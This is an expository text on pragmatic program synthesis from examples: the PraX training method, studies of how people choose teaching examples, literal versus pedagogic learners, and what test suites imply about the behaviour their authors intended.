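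### Working out each part of a program separately

Vaduguru and colleagues tried to avoid comparing whole programs. A program in the grid language amounts to nine choices, such as where to put the box's left edge, each with at most seven options. Their method works out the probabilities for each choice as if it had nothing to do with the others, and multiplies the results:

P(program | examples) ≈ P(left edge | examples) × P(right edge | examples) × ... × P(colour rule | examples)

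The literal listener sets the probability of a particular left edge to the fraction of consistent programs that have it. The speaker and pragmatic listener then deal with the left edge alone, so they compare seven alternatives instead of 17,976. The synthesizer tries combinations of choices in order of probability, starting with the most probable, and stops at the first that fits the examples or after 50 attempts.

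In the four-cell game, this approximation can give probability to impossible segments. Suppose a segment is treated as two choices, its left end and its right end, and the only example is "cell 1: empty". Each end could be cell 2, 3 or 4. Multiplying the two ends' probabilities gives a total of 14% to impossible segments, such as one that starts at cell 4 and ends at cell 2. But once an example shows that a cell is filled, the left end must be at or before that cell and the right end at or after it. The two ends then no longer constrain each other, so the approximation is exact for the literal listener.

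In the experiments, literal and pragmatic synthesizers both did poorly with randomly chosen examples. The simulated pragmatic speaker's examples were informative enough for the approximate pragmatic listener to match the exact one.

On examples from people, the approximate pragmatic listener did worse than the exact one. Surprisingly, the approximate literal listener did better than its exact counterpart, even on examples that people had written for the exact version. Vaduguru and colleagues suggest that people may convey a program part by part, for instance by choosing a symbol to show where one edge lies. A simpler explanation is that the exact literal listener has to break ties arbitrarily, whereas the approximate one prefers programs made of parts that many consistent programs share.

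In this study, the researchers still listed every program to work out the fractions. To avoid listing them, they trained a neural network to estimate the fractions from random examples. The pragmatic listener built on this network did worse than the other two, probably because small errors in each part grow when the method multiplies the parts together and then reasons about the speaker.

### PraX: two networks that write examples for each other

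A different approach does the pragmatic reasoning while training neural networks, using small samples of programs and examples instead of a full table. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, by Saujas Vaduguru, Daniel Fried and Yewen Pu, describes one version, called PraX. It uses two networks, both starting from the same small pre-trained language model. The synthesizer takes examples and writes a regular expression. The speaker takes a regular expression and the examples given so far and writes the next example.

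First, both networks learn from 100,000 random expressions, each with three sets of randomly chosen examples. This gives a rough literal listener and a rough literal speaker. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw 1,024 new regular expressions.
2. For each one, have the speaker networks suggest possible next examples that are true of it.
3. Have the synthesizer networks suggest rival expressions that fit all the examples so far.
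4. Check which suggested examples fit which rivals. This produces a small table like the one in the proof.
5. Apply the pragmatic speaker's formula to this table and keep the example with the highest probability, which is the one that fits the fewest rivals.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the expression has ten examples.
7. Train both networks on everything collected so far, then start the next round.

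Sampling works here because the rivals come from the synthesizer network, which generates expressions to which it assigns high probability given the examples. These are the expressions the next example needs to rule out. A random sample of regular expressions would contain almost no real competitors, because most expressions don't fit a given set of examples.

In use, the synthesizer writes 500 candidate expressions, discards those that don't fit the examples and ranks the rest by the probability the network gives them, without reasoning explicitly about the speaker. Unlike a distilled ranking, this order can change with the examples, so cycles are not an obstacle in principle.

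The researchers compared PraX with the network trained only on random examples and with a copy of that network further trained on examples from people. To collect the human examples, they asked computer science graduate students to write examples for 440 expressions, as if asking another person to write the expression for them. Other students tried to pick out the intended expression from five, and two checkers both succeeded for 80% of the expressions. The researchers used 400 of the 440 sets of examples for training and the other 40 to decide which round of PraX to use. PraX therefore depended on a little human data, although it never trained on any.

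Eleven graduate students then tried to convey a total of 340 expressions to the three synthesizers. They gave one example at a time, saw the synthesizer's best guess after each, and could move on after ten examples.

| Synthesizer network | Success within ten examples | Standard error | Success rate averaged over the ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random examples | 0.434 | 0.047 | 0.233 |
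| Then trained on 400 human-annotated expressions | 0.587 | 0.047 | 0.349 |
| Then trained with PraX | 0.661 | 0.043 | 0.373 |

PraX clearly did better than the version trained on random examples. Its lead over the version trained on human examples is small relative to the standard errors, so those two seem to have performed about equally well. But PraX didn't require people to write training examples.

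PraX might have won this comparison simply because its networks trained for longer. To partly address this, the researchers trained the starting network for three passes through the random data instead of one. This helped, but PraX still improved significantly on the result. A single large round also did worse than five smaller ones that used the same number of expressions in total, which suggests that the examples become more useful as the networks improve.

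During training, the speaker network came to assign higher probabilities to examples that people had written, although it had never trained on any. Choosing examples that rule out rival programs therefore made its choices more like people's, which is some evidence that people choose examples in the way the model assumes.

### What PraX shows about generalisation

In the study, a guess counted as correct only if it matched the same strings as the target program; fitting the examples was not enough. A program that matched only the user's example strings would therefore be wrong unless the user wanted just those strings. So the improvement is in finding the general rule the user intended.

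In one published case, a user wanted 4A{2,}, which matches a 4 followed by at least two As, and gave a 4 followed by a long run of As as an example. The network trained on random examples produced a pattern that required only one A, while PraX produced the correct pattern. The researchers' explanation is that a user who wanted to allow a single A would have shown the string 4A.

In the other case, a user gave four matching strings: Aiii, Bii, BBiiii and a run of As followed by "ii". The literal network's guess allowed only As or Bs before the i's, whereas PraX correctly allowed any capital letters. Under the size principle, the literal network's answer would have ranked higher because it matches fewer strings. A reason to prefer the broader rule is that a user who wanted only As and Bs could have given Cii as a string that shouldn't match. PraX might also have learned from its training examples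 that people use a couple of letters to stand for the whole alphabet. Two selected cases aren't enough to tell which of these explains the difference, but they show that training on informative examples can make a synthesizer generalise more as well as less.

The evidence covers only programs much like those in the training data. The targets came from the same templates as the training expressions, and the researchers left out long expressions that would have been hard to read. Participants understood regular expressions and could respond to wrong guesses. Even so, PraX failed on about a third of the expressions after ten examples.

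The 40 sets of examples set aside for choosing the training round come closer to a test without feedback, since the people who wrote them never saw a synthesizer's guess. PraX generally improved on these sets over the first several rounds and then levelled off. But the researchers picked the round that did best on these sets, so they aren't an independent measure of PraX's success.

### Beyond regular expressions

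The PraX researchers suggest two possible next steps: general Python code, and specifications that combine examples with ordinary language. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) builds on Pu and colleagues' work and applies pragmatic reasoning to code written by large language models. Chan and Cotterell also cite PleaSQLarify, a system that uses pragmatic ideas to repair misunderstandings when people query a database in ordinary language. Both settings differ from programming by example, so success there would not show that a synthesizer can infer more from a user's choice of inputs.

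Other recent systems for richer languages ask the user questions instead. In one case from *Choose, Don't Label*, the task is to blur faces in photographs. The user's example leaves Alice's face unblurred, but Alice is blonde and smiling in that photo, so the intended program might spare Alice or spare people who smile. A user who thought about the ambiguity could have picked a photo in which Alice wasn't smiling. The system doesn't rely on users doing this and asks about such a case directly.

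*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with programs that use neural networks to recognise objects or digits. Its system, SmartLabel, chooses the question whose least helpful answer would rule out the most programs. It found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions.

These programs also cause problems for the yes-or-no table that the single-example proof depends on. In one of Barnaby and colleagues' cases, the user wants to crop photos to the people holding baseball bats, but the object detector misses a bat. The intended program gives the wrong output for the user's example, so an ordinary consistency check would reject it. SmartLabel avoids this by allowing for several possible detections and keeping any program that could have produced the user's output. A pragmatic listener could instead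 weigh each program by how likely the detector was to make the mistake that program requires. The table would then contain degrees of fit, and the proof would no longer guarantee a fixed ranking, even for a single example.

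## How people choose examples, and what a wrong model of them costs

The pragmatic speaker in the RSA model favours examples that rule out many programs. People choose examples in other ways, so a synthesizer that relies on this model can infer the wrong program from a correct example.

### Clear cases before borderline ones

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants first laid out photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then showed the robot cards one at a time and told it the labels, using as few cards as they thought necessary. The robot learned nothing and only followed movement with its gaze, but the participants did not know that.

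If the robot only has to find the boundary between graspable and non-graspable objects, the two cards on either side of it form a teaching set. Nobody started near the boundary. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. They used about eight cards on average. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear examples.

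A pragmatic listener could misread this habit. Suppose five cards lie in a row, the boundary is in one of the four gaps between them, and the speaker shows one card from each side. With α = 1, a speaker shows the two outermost cards with probability 0.12 if they mean an end gap, but 0.086 if they mean a middle gap, because a middle gap leaves more pairs to choose from. The listener therefore favours each end gap over each middle gap by 1.4 to 1. But if people start with the outermost cards wherever the boundary lies, their choice gives no information about which gap they mean.

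Khan and colleagues suggest that the participants' approach makes sense if the robot might attend to other features, such as colour. Two borderline objects are about equally graspable but may differ a lot in colour, so a learner could easily think that colour explains the labels. In their analysis, the learner picks at random among the single-feature rules that fit the examples. If there are three irrelevant features and the two objects differ by a third of the possible range on each, a learner shown borderline objects is wrong half the time, no better than guessing. Showing objects from the two extremes instead reduces the error to 37.5%. Without irrelevant features, the error would be zero for the borderline pair and 25% for the extreme pair. So the participants may have been choosing informative examples after all, but for a learner that considers more rules than the teaching-set calculation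 includes.

People also prefer positive examples, as users of the regular-expression synthesizer did. In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha described a related habit, the "positive test strategy" of checking a rule by trying cases where you expect it to hold. Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues found in the 1990s that software testers do this too, favouring inputs that the specification treats as valid over inputs that might break the program. If someone's tests contain no invalid inputs, the reason may be this habit rather than a view about how the program should handle such inputs.

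### Examples that leave the program open

In the user studies of pragmatic synthesizers, people could see each guess and correct it. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, gave participants no feedback. They gave 39 people, 25 of them with a computer science background, verbal descriptions of six simple list programs, such as one that returns the largest element. For each program, participants wrote up to ten examples that they thought would teach it to a computer. The researchers then ran five synthesizers on the examples and reported the accuracy of whichever did best.

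For most of the programs, the participants' examples were not good enough. One of the programs checks whether a list is in ascending order. Only three of the 25 participants with a computer science background, and none of the 14 without one, gave examples from which any of the synthesizers learned a fully accurate version. But examples written by a specialist, who unlike the participants knew how the synthesizers worked, led at least one synthesizer to a perfect program for all six tasks.

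The participants' problem was not a shortage of examples, since they usually gave more than the specialist. For the largest element, they gave between six and seven on average and the specialist gave three, but the specialist's lists were longer and more varied. The wrong programs show why this matters:

- Someone who wanted the last element of a list gave two lists of four elements, and a synthesizer learned to return the fourth element. The specialist used a single list of six, for which "the last element" was a simpler program than "the sixth element".
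- Someone who wanted to check for ascending order gave three sorted lists that began with 0 or 1 and an unsorted one that began with 3. A synthesizer learned that a list is sorted if its first element is less than 2.

Some participants also misread the task or made mistakes, but removing the faulty examples did not solve the problem.

Randomly generated examples did significantly better than people's in three of six comparisons, though sometimes with only one of the two generation methods. One method produced lists of up to 100 elements, which few people would type. The other matched the lengths of the participants' lists, so length alone does not explain the difference.

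None of the five synthesizers reasoned about why the user had chosen the examples, so the study does not show whether a pragmatic one would have done better. It probably would not have in the four-element case, because a list of five would have ruled out the wrong program whether the user wanted the fourth element or the last. The choice of a four-element list therefore favors neither program, and only the prior can separate them.

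Some people struggle to find an example that distinguishes the intended program from others, even when a synthesizer tells them that several programs fit. In an online test, participants had to teach the computer to keep the numbers that are not divisible by 4, starting from the example "1, 4, 5" → "1, 5". Keeping only odd numbers would give the same result, so they had to add a number such as 2. Eight of the 30 people who completed the test needed several attempts, and three of those eight gave up.

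### Alternatives the teacher does not think of

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, investigated why confident teachers fail. They told 20 people that a machine lit up when blocks B and E were both on top of it, regardless of the other three blocks. Each person wrote at least three examples, and 8.2 on average, for someone who knew nothing about the machine. Their average confidence that the learner would understand was 6.05 out of 7.

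Ten learners saw each teacher's examples, and each learner predicted what the machine would do with each of the 31 combinations of blocks. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. Of those who described the wrong rule, 42 knew that some combination of blocks mattered but had the wrong one. Another 45 described a different kind of rule, for example that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

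To test whether the examples were at fault, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a model of a learner who expects a helpful teacher. When the model considered only 30 rules, each with one block or two blocks joined by "and" or "or", it assigned more than 95% probability to the right rule for 15 of the 20 teachers. When it considered 120 rules, which could combine "and" with "or", it identified the right rule for only five teachers. The examples were good at ruling out the alternatives that the teachers probably had in mind, but the learners considered others. In a second experiment, learners first saw similar machines that also worked by combinations of blocks, and they did better with the same examples.

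Aboody and colleagues also ran the model without the assumption that a teacher had chosen the examples. Without it, the model passed the 95% mark for 13 teachers instead of 15 with the simpler rules, and for 2 instead of 5 with the larger set. Modelling the teacher therefore helped, but far less than having the right list of alternatives.

A synthesizer usually has many more candidate programs than a person would think of, including much stranger ones. A user who gives "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman" is unlikely to imagine a program that takes the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", and so has no reason to rule it out. *Small-Step Live Programming by Example* (2021), which tested a synthesizer with 13 programmers, uses the term "user-synthesizer gap" for the mismatch between what users think a tool can do and what it actually does.

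Communication can also fail when the examples do rule out the wrong answer, because the person reading them may not check them all. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the designer shows typically two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers had a language model edit a correct program for the puzzle to try to reproduce a person's wrong answer, and this worked for about half of the 7,402 wrong attempts they analysed.

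Of the reproduced attempts, 20.9% matched a rule that fitted some of the designer's examples but not all. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd shape red and the others blue. Some people coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Only 1.7% of the reproduced attempts matched a rule that fitted every example and still gave the wrong answer, so ambiguity in the designer's examples explains few of these mistakes. On the puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong, that share was higher, at 6.7%, for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate language model in the study.

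Rules that fitted only some of the examples were about twice as likely to fit the first ones as the last ones. People may form a rule early and stop checking it. But LeGris and colleagues note that designers may put simpler examples first, in which case a rule that misses a later exception would still fit the early examples. The researchers searched only for programs close to the correct one, so they may have missed some kinds of mistake.

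### What a missing example means

A pragmatic listener also draws conclusions from examples the user could have given but did not, and children reason similarly about teachers. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. Some children saw an adult make it squeak after saying she would show them how it worked. Others saw an adult make it squeak apparently by accident. The children who had been taught explored the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions. Exploring less is reasonable if the teacher knows everything the toy does and would show all of it, but here that assumption led the children to miss functions she had not shown.

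For a synthesizer, an omission is harder to interpret. Suppose a user gives several examples of two-word names and none with three words. The omission could mean several things:

- **Not wanted.** The program should not handle three-word names, or there are none in the column.
- **Obvious.** The user thinks it is clear that the surname is the last word, however many words there are.
- **Never thought of.** Names like "Ludwig van Beethoven" did not occur to the user.

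There is evidence for the last two. In Khan and colleagues' study, three teachers who were free to explain themselves in ordinary language showed only graspable objects. The researchers suspect these teachers felt they had already described the rule and did not need negative examples. Aboody and colleagues' learners came up with rules about distance and spelling that the teachers seem never to have considered.

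How much an omission means also depends on who made it. Hocquette and colleagues found that people with a computer science background often included a basic case for a recursive program, such as the empty list. Leaving it out is therefore slightly more informative when they do it than when someone who has never programmed does.

### Wrongly assuming a teacher

A synthesizer can mistakenly ignore a user's attempt to teach it, or treat examples as teaching when the user didn't intend them that way. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare these mistakes for robots that learn a goal from watching a person. They call a person literal if the person simply pursues the goal, and pedagogic if the person acts in a way that will inform the robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

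In their illustration, a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not, both walk on the pavement. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it assigns zero, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass.

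The table shows the average squared error of these probabilities, where zero is perfect. The last row is for a robot that treats the person as equally likely to be literal or pedagogic.

| Robot's assumption | Person is teaching | Person is not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Pedagogic | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half and half | 0.02 | 0.18 |

A literal robot with a teacher does much better than a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching (0.06 against 0.25). Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same goal:

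1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible match for a pedagogic person, so with that person it does at least as well as the literal robot.
2. A pedagogic person chooses actions that suit the literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with that person as with a literal one.
3. The literal robot is the best possible match for a literal person, so with that person it does at least as well as the pedagogic robot.

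Together, these steps show that the literal robot with a teacher does better than the pedagogic robot with a non-teacher. The proof holds even if people are far from ideal teachers, as long as they do at least as well with the literal robot as they would by not teaching.

However, the proof compares how the robots do with different people, so it does not establish which robot to build. The literal robot does better partly because its person is more helpful. In the grass example, wrongly choosing the literal robot makes the result 0.06 worse, and wrongly choosing the pedagogic one makes it 0.08 worse. The pedagogic robot is therefore the better choice if more than 60% of people teach. The literal robot is safer in that its worst result is better.

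A synthesizer also has to meet the condition in the third step. On Pu and colleagues' grid, all programs have equally many true examples, so the best match for a user who picks squares at random is a synthesizer that treats all consistent programs alike. For users who pick random positive strings for a regular expression, the best match is a synthesizer that uses the size principle, so the proof does not cover one that only checks for consistency.

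### When people really are teaching

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of the three colours could be safe or lose the player points, so the robot had eight possibilities to choose between. In one condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the other, they knew that another person would learn from watching them, and they also earned that person's points.

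As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. This was surprising because its model of teachers used settings chosen to match these same people's behaviour. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, as expected.

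One explanation is that people trying to teach do not always do so. In the teaching condition, the teaching model described only 70% of people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues point out that tailoring teaching to what a learner doesn't know takes a lot of mental effort, which gives people a reason to use an easier strategy.

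The mixture does not fully explain the result, because even at 90% the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that these departures hurt the literal robot less. A robot that uses a precise model of teaching draws stronger conclusions from each action, so its performance suffers more when the model is wrong.

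The evidence from program synthesis instead favors pragmatic models. When Pu and colleagues replayed old examples, pragmatic synthesizers did better than literal ones, even with examples that people had written for a literal synthesizer. One possible reason is that everyone in those studies was trying to communicate a program, while people on the tile grid also had to earn points by reaching a goal. Another is that the literal baselines differed. Milli and Dragan's literal robot had a detailed model of how people move when they are not teaching, whereas the literal synthesizers chose at random among programs consistent with the examples.

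### Hedging, estimating and asking

When it is unclear whether a user is teaching, a synthesizer can average over the possibilities, as Navarro and colleagues do for strong and weak sampling. In the grass example, the half-and-half robot does nearly as well as the better of the other two robots, whichever kind of person it meets. Averaging works there because each person is exactly one kind or the other.

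Hedging worked less well with real people. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic moves. This model predicted people's behaviour far better, but the robot's guesses about the tiles did not improve. Estimating how pedagogically each person behaved did not help either. Such an estimate would be even harder for a synthesizer that has only two or three examples from each user.

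Milli and Dragan explain how a better model of behaviour can fail to improve the guesses, or even make them worse. Their illustration can be adapted to two programs, A and B, and nine examples from users. Users who want A give example 1 twice and example 2 once. Users who want B give example 2 twice and example 3 four times. An accurate model gives example 2 a probability of 1/3 under either program, so a synthesizer that starts with A and B equally likely still rates them equally after seeing example 2. A distorted model that raises this probability to 2/3 under B makes worse predictions, but it leads the synthesizer to favour B by 2 to 1, which is the right ratio because two of the three users who gave example 2 wanted B.

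The distorted model does better here only because the synthesizer's prior is wrong. The prior gives A and B equal probability, although twice as many of the nine examples come from users who want B as from users who want A, and the model's error happens to cancel this one. Because priors over programs are rarely exact, a model of users that does well in a psychology experiment still needs to be tested on whether it helps the synthesizer find the right program.

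Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of building more elaborate models of people. For a synthesizer, that could mean telling users what their examples leave ambiguous. *A hierarchical Bayesian model of adaptive teaching* (2024) reports two online experiments with 312 adults in total. Teachers changed their examples in response to learners' feedback, and learners gave more feedback when the examples did not fit what they already knew.

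The wording of the feedback can greatly affect whether people complete a task. In the online test with the numbers not divisible by 4, some participants saw only how many programs fitted their examples. Others also saw advice, such as to provide more examples or add a missing step. With the advice, 93% completed that task, compared with 53% without it. But only 30 of the 161 people who started the test finished it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

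Asking the user for another example is most useful when the synthesizer would otherwise have to guess why a case was left out. For instance, it could show the user "Ludwig van Beethoven" and ask for the output. If the user types "Mr Beethoven", the program should take the last word. If the user says that such names never occur, the synthesizer can ignore them. If the user had never thought about such names, the question makes them decide how to handle them.

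## What a test suite says about the behaviour its author wanted

A synthesizer cannot always query the user about a missing case, and often it has only a test suite that someone wrote earlier, perhaps for another purpose. What a reader can infer from the choice of inputs then depends on why the author wrote the tests. Few test authors fully fit the pragmatic model, which assumes that the author knows the intended program, picks inputs that will help the reader find it, gives only correct outputs and has the same alternative programs in mind as the reader.

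### Four reasons for writing tests

Authors put samples in a problem statement for people to read. Many Python functions begin with a docstring, a short description that may include an example or two, and these examples fit the pragmatic model about as well as test cases ever do. Suppose a function finds the elements that two lists have in common, and its docstring shows that [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] give [2, 3]. The 3 comes before the 2 in both inputs, so a program that kept the order of either list would return [3, 2]. The author could easily have used lists that were already sorted, so this choice looks like a deliberate hint that the output should be sorted.

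Contest organisers write hidden tests to catch wrong submissions. Suppose contestants must find the largest sum of any non-empty run of consecutive numbers in a list. The tests might include [-3, -1, -2] → -1, which catches programs that start with a best sum of zero, and a list of 200,000 numbers, which catches programs that are too slow. The organisers know the right program and think hard about the alternatives, but they don't want contestants to learn from the tests. Anyone who saw the tests could still learn a lot, because each one points to a mistake the organisers expected.

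In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996), Bergadano and Gunetti automated a similar strategy. Their method takes a program and a set of alternatives, and starts with no tests. It repeatedly finds an alternative that fits all the tests so far, looks for an input on which that alternative and the program differ, and adds the input to the tests. Once the only alternatives left behave identically to the program, the tests are a teaching set. Bergadano and Gunetti argue that no single list of alternatives suits every program, so the programmer should describe the likely mistakes for each one. For a program that checks whether an item is in a list, one such description gives 16 alternatives.

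Developers write regression tests to check that a repair works and that later changes don't undo it. The benchmark SWE-bench uses such tests to grade language models. Each task is based on a real repair from an open-source Python project. The model receives the report of the problem (the "issue") and the code as it was before the repair, and writes its own repair (a "patch") without access to the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' repair, while others pass on both and check that nothing else has broken.

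One task concerns how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developers tested only a string password ("secret"). That was enough to check the developers' own repair, but it does not show what should happen if the password is a number.

No one chooses most machine-generated tests one by one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduces EvalPlus, a test generator for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. For each task, ChatGPT read a reference solution and suggested about 30 inputs. EvalPlus then made about 1,000 more through small random changes, which could turn [6, 8, 1] into [6, 8, 2] or [8, 1]. It ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. A synthesizer should treat such inputs as weak samples and learn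 only from the outputs.

The inputs missing from a machine-generated suite can still be informative. For 83 of the tasks, people wrote conditions that valid inputs must meet, such as n > 0, and EvalPlus discarded inputs that broke them. If a suite contains hundreds of numbers and none is negative, a person probably ruled negative numbers out.

The table compares the four kinds of test with the assumptions of the pragmatic model.

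| Kind of test | Does the author know the intended program? | Do the inputs aim to inform a reader? | Are the outputs correct? | Which alternatives does the author consider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring samples | Usually | Yes | Usually | Ways a reader might misunderstand |
| Hidden contest tests | Yes | No, they aim to catch mistakes | Usually | Plausible wrong submissions |
| Regression tests | Yes, for the part under repair | No, they aim to check one change | Usually | Mainly the old, faulty code |
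| Machine-generated tests | There is no author, only a reference solution | No | Only if the reference solution is | None, unless the generator uses a list of wrong programs |

Reference solutions can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions (11%). One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December because a missing pair of brackets made the limit for 30-day months apply to every month. None of the original tests exposed the mistake. A test suite generated from that solution would have included the wrong answer as an example, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before generating tests from them.

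### Four tests for a sorting function

A reader can learn a lot from a small test suite if its tests were chosen carefully. Suppose someone finds four tests for a function whose name doesn't indicate what it does.

| Test | A wrong program that only this test excludes | What the author's choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| [] → [] | Puts the first element in the output, then inserts the others in order, so it crashes if there is no first element | An empty list is a valid input, not an error |
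| [7] → [7] | Returns an empty list whenever the input has fewer than two elements | The author routinely checks the smallest sizes |
| [2, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 2] | Sorts the list but removes repeated elements | Repeated elements occur, and the function should keep them |
| [3, 2, 1] → [1, 2, 3] | Goes through the list once, swapping neighbours that are out of order | The function should sort a list however disordered it is |

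Suppose an author writes four tests for a function, and each test catches a wrong program that passes the other three. For example, a program that goes through the list once, swapping neighbours that are out of order, correctly turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2] but turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3]. An author who picks such tests probably has a general sorting function in mind. The test with repeated elements is the most informative about what the function should do, because removing repeats and keeping them are both common goals. The one-element test is the least informative, since few plausible functions that pass the other tests would fail it.

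Every number in the suite has one digit, so a program that sorts numbers as text would still pass, although it would put 10 before 9.

None of the numbers is negative either. This is good evidence that the author didn't want the function to ignore minus signs, which would put 1 before -3. An author who wanted that would probably have included a negative number, because only a negative number could show it. The omission is much weaker evidence about whether the function should handle negative numbers at all.

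Suppose authors include a negative number in their tests 90% of the time when they want the function to ignore minus signs, 20% of the time when they want ordinary numerical order, and never when they expect no negative numbers. A test suite with no negative numbers then favours ordinary order over ignoring minus signs by 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1. But it favours "no negative numbers expected" over ordinary order by only 1 to 0.8, or 1.25 to 1.

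A synthesizer often doesn't need to answer that last question. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, lets a specification define the right output for some inputs and leave the rest as "don't care" cases. She sees little point in testing an input if any output is acceptable. If negative numbers are "don't care" cases here, any output for them is acceptable, so a program that sorts them in the ordinary way is safe in either case.

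The exception is an author who wants the function to report an error when it receives a negative number. A careful author would have tested for that error, so the lack of such a test is evidence that the author didn't want it, though weak evidence, because testers tend to neglect invalid inputs.

Weyuker also warns that people end up using features that nobody was expected to use. She suggests stating in the specification if the author tested the program only for certain uses, so that readers do not have to guess this from the tests.

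### Why testers choose the edges

The empty list and the one-element list are boundary values, inputs at or next to the edge of a range. Testers learn to include them because programmers often make mistakes there, such as writing "more than" instead of "at least". A reader who knows this convention can infer more from a test than it strictly establishes.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders above some minimum. Orders are in whole pounds, up to £100. One test shows that a £30 order is charged for delivery, and another shows that a £65 order isn't. The minimum could be anything from £31 to £65, and a synthesizer that checks only for consistency and has no prior preference gives each of the 35 possibilities a probability of about 3%. Now suppose that half of all testers use the exact minimum as their free-delivery test, and the other half pick an order at random from those that qualify.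 If the tester chose the £30 order without regard to the minimum, the probability that the minimum is £65 rises to 61%.

The same inference would be wrong for examples chosen by many other people. In Khan and colleagues' study, the teachers who showed a robot which objects it could grasp all started with examples far from the boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects. A synthesizer therefore needs some idea of whether a tester or an untrained user chose the examples.

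The convention also makes some tests less informative. Testers try the empty list on nearly every function that takes a list, so a reader can infer little from its presence about which function they had in mind. The expected output still shows whether the function should return an empty list, zero or an error.

Rules for when to stop testing can give similar clues. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) describes one common rule, which is to stop once the tests have run every statement in the program. An author who follows it adds inputs to reach code that the tests have not yet run, so if one input looks odd, there is a good chance that the code has a special case for it.

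### When the tests are enough to infer the program

Tests can run every statement in a program without showing what the program does. In 1983 Elaine Weyuker proposed a more demanding standard, based on what someone could infer from the tests. As Bergadano and Gunetti restate it, a program synthesizer receives the test inputs and the program's actual outputs. The tests are "inference adequate" if the synthesizer infers a program that behaves like both the original program and its specification. They are "program adequate" if the result matches only the original program, and "specification adequate" if it matches only the specification.

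Suppose the specification for the sorting suite asks for ordinary sorting, but the program wrongly removes repeated elements. The four tests include [2, 1, 2] → [1, 2], so the synthesizer may infer a program with the same fault, which would make the tests program adequate. If the author leaves that test out, the other three outputs are all correct and the fault goes unnoticed. The synthesizer will then probably infer ordinary sorting, which matches the specification but not the program.

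Whether a suite is adequate in this sense depends on the synthesizer. A synthesizer with a built-in sort command might need only two of the four tests, while one that always returns a lookup table would not infer sorting however many tests it was given.

Weyuker's 1986 paper lists properties that any standard of test adequacy should have, one of which is that adding tests to an adequate suite never makes it inadequate. A pragmatic synthesizer may violate this property, as it may violate Goldman and Mathias's condition against collusion, because a correct extra example can change its guess. A suite that leads the synthesizer to the right program could therefore stop doing so when a colleague adds another correct test. Most suites grow this way, with several people adding tests over the years.

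Weyuker's standard is also hard to apply, since no general method can decide whether two programs behave identically. Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, replace her yes-or-no answer with a score. They divide the tests into groups, infer a model of the program from all but one, and check how well it predicts the outputs in the group left out. They repeat this for each group and average the results. An earlier version relied on theory that assumes tests are chosen at random, but testers pick some inputs to reach a particular part of the code and others because they expect faults there.

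One of Fraser and Walkinshaw's examples is a program that calculates body mass index from height and weight and puts it in one of five categories. Five tests run every branch of the code but miss a fault that labels some people of normal weight "overweight". A model inferred from these tests does not use weight at all and scores zero. A model inferred from a second set, with 76 tests, scores 0.97, but the set covers only the "normal" and "underweight" categories. The model predicts the tests held out from inference very well because they omit the same three categories. Fraser and Walkinshaw therefore combine the score with a measure of how much of the code the tests run. In experiments on 18 pieces of Java code, test sets that did well on this combined measure found significantly more faults than sets built to standard criteria.

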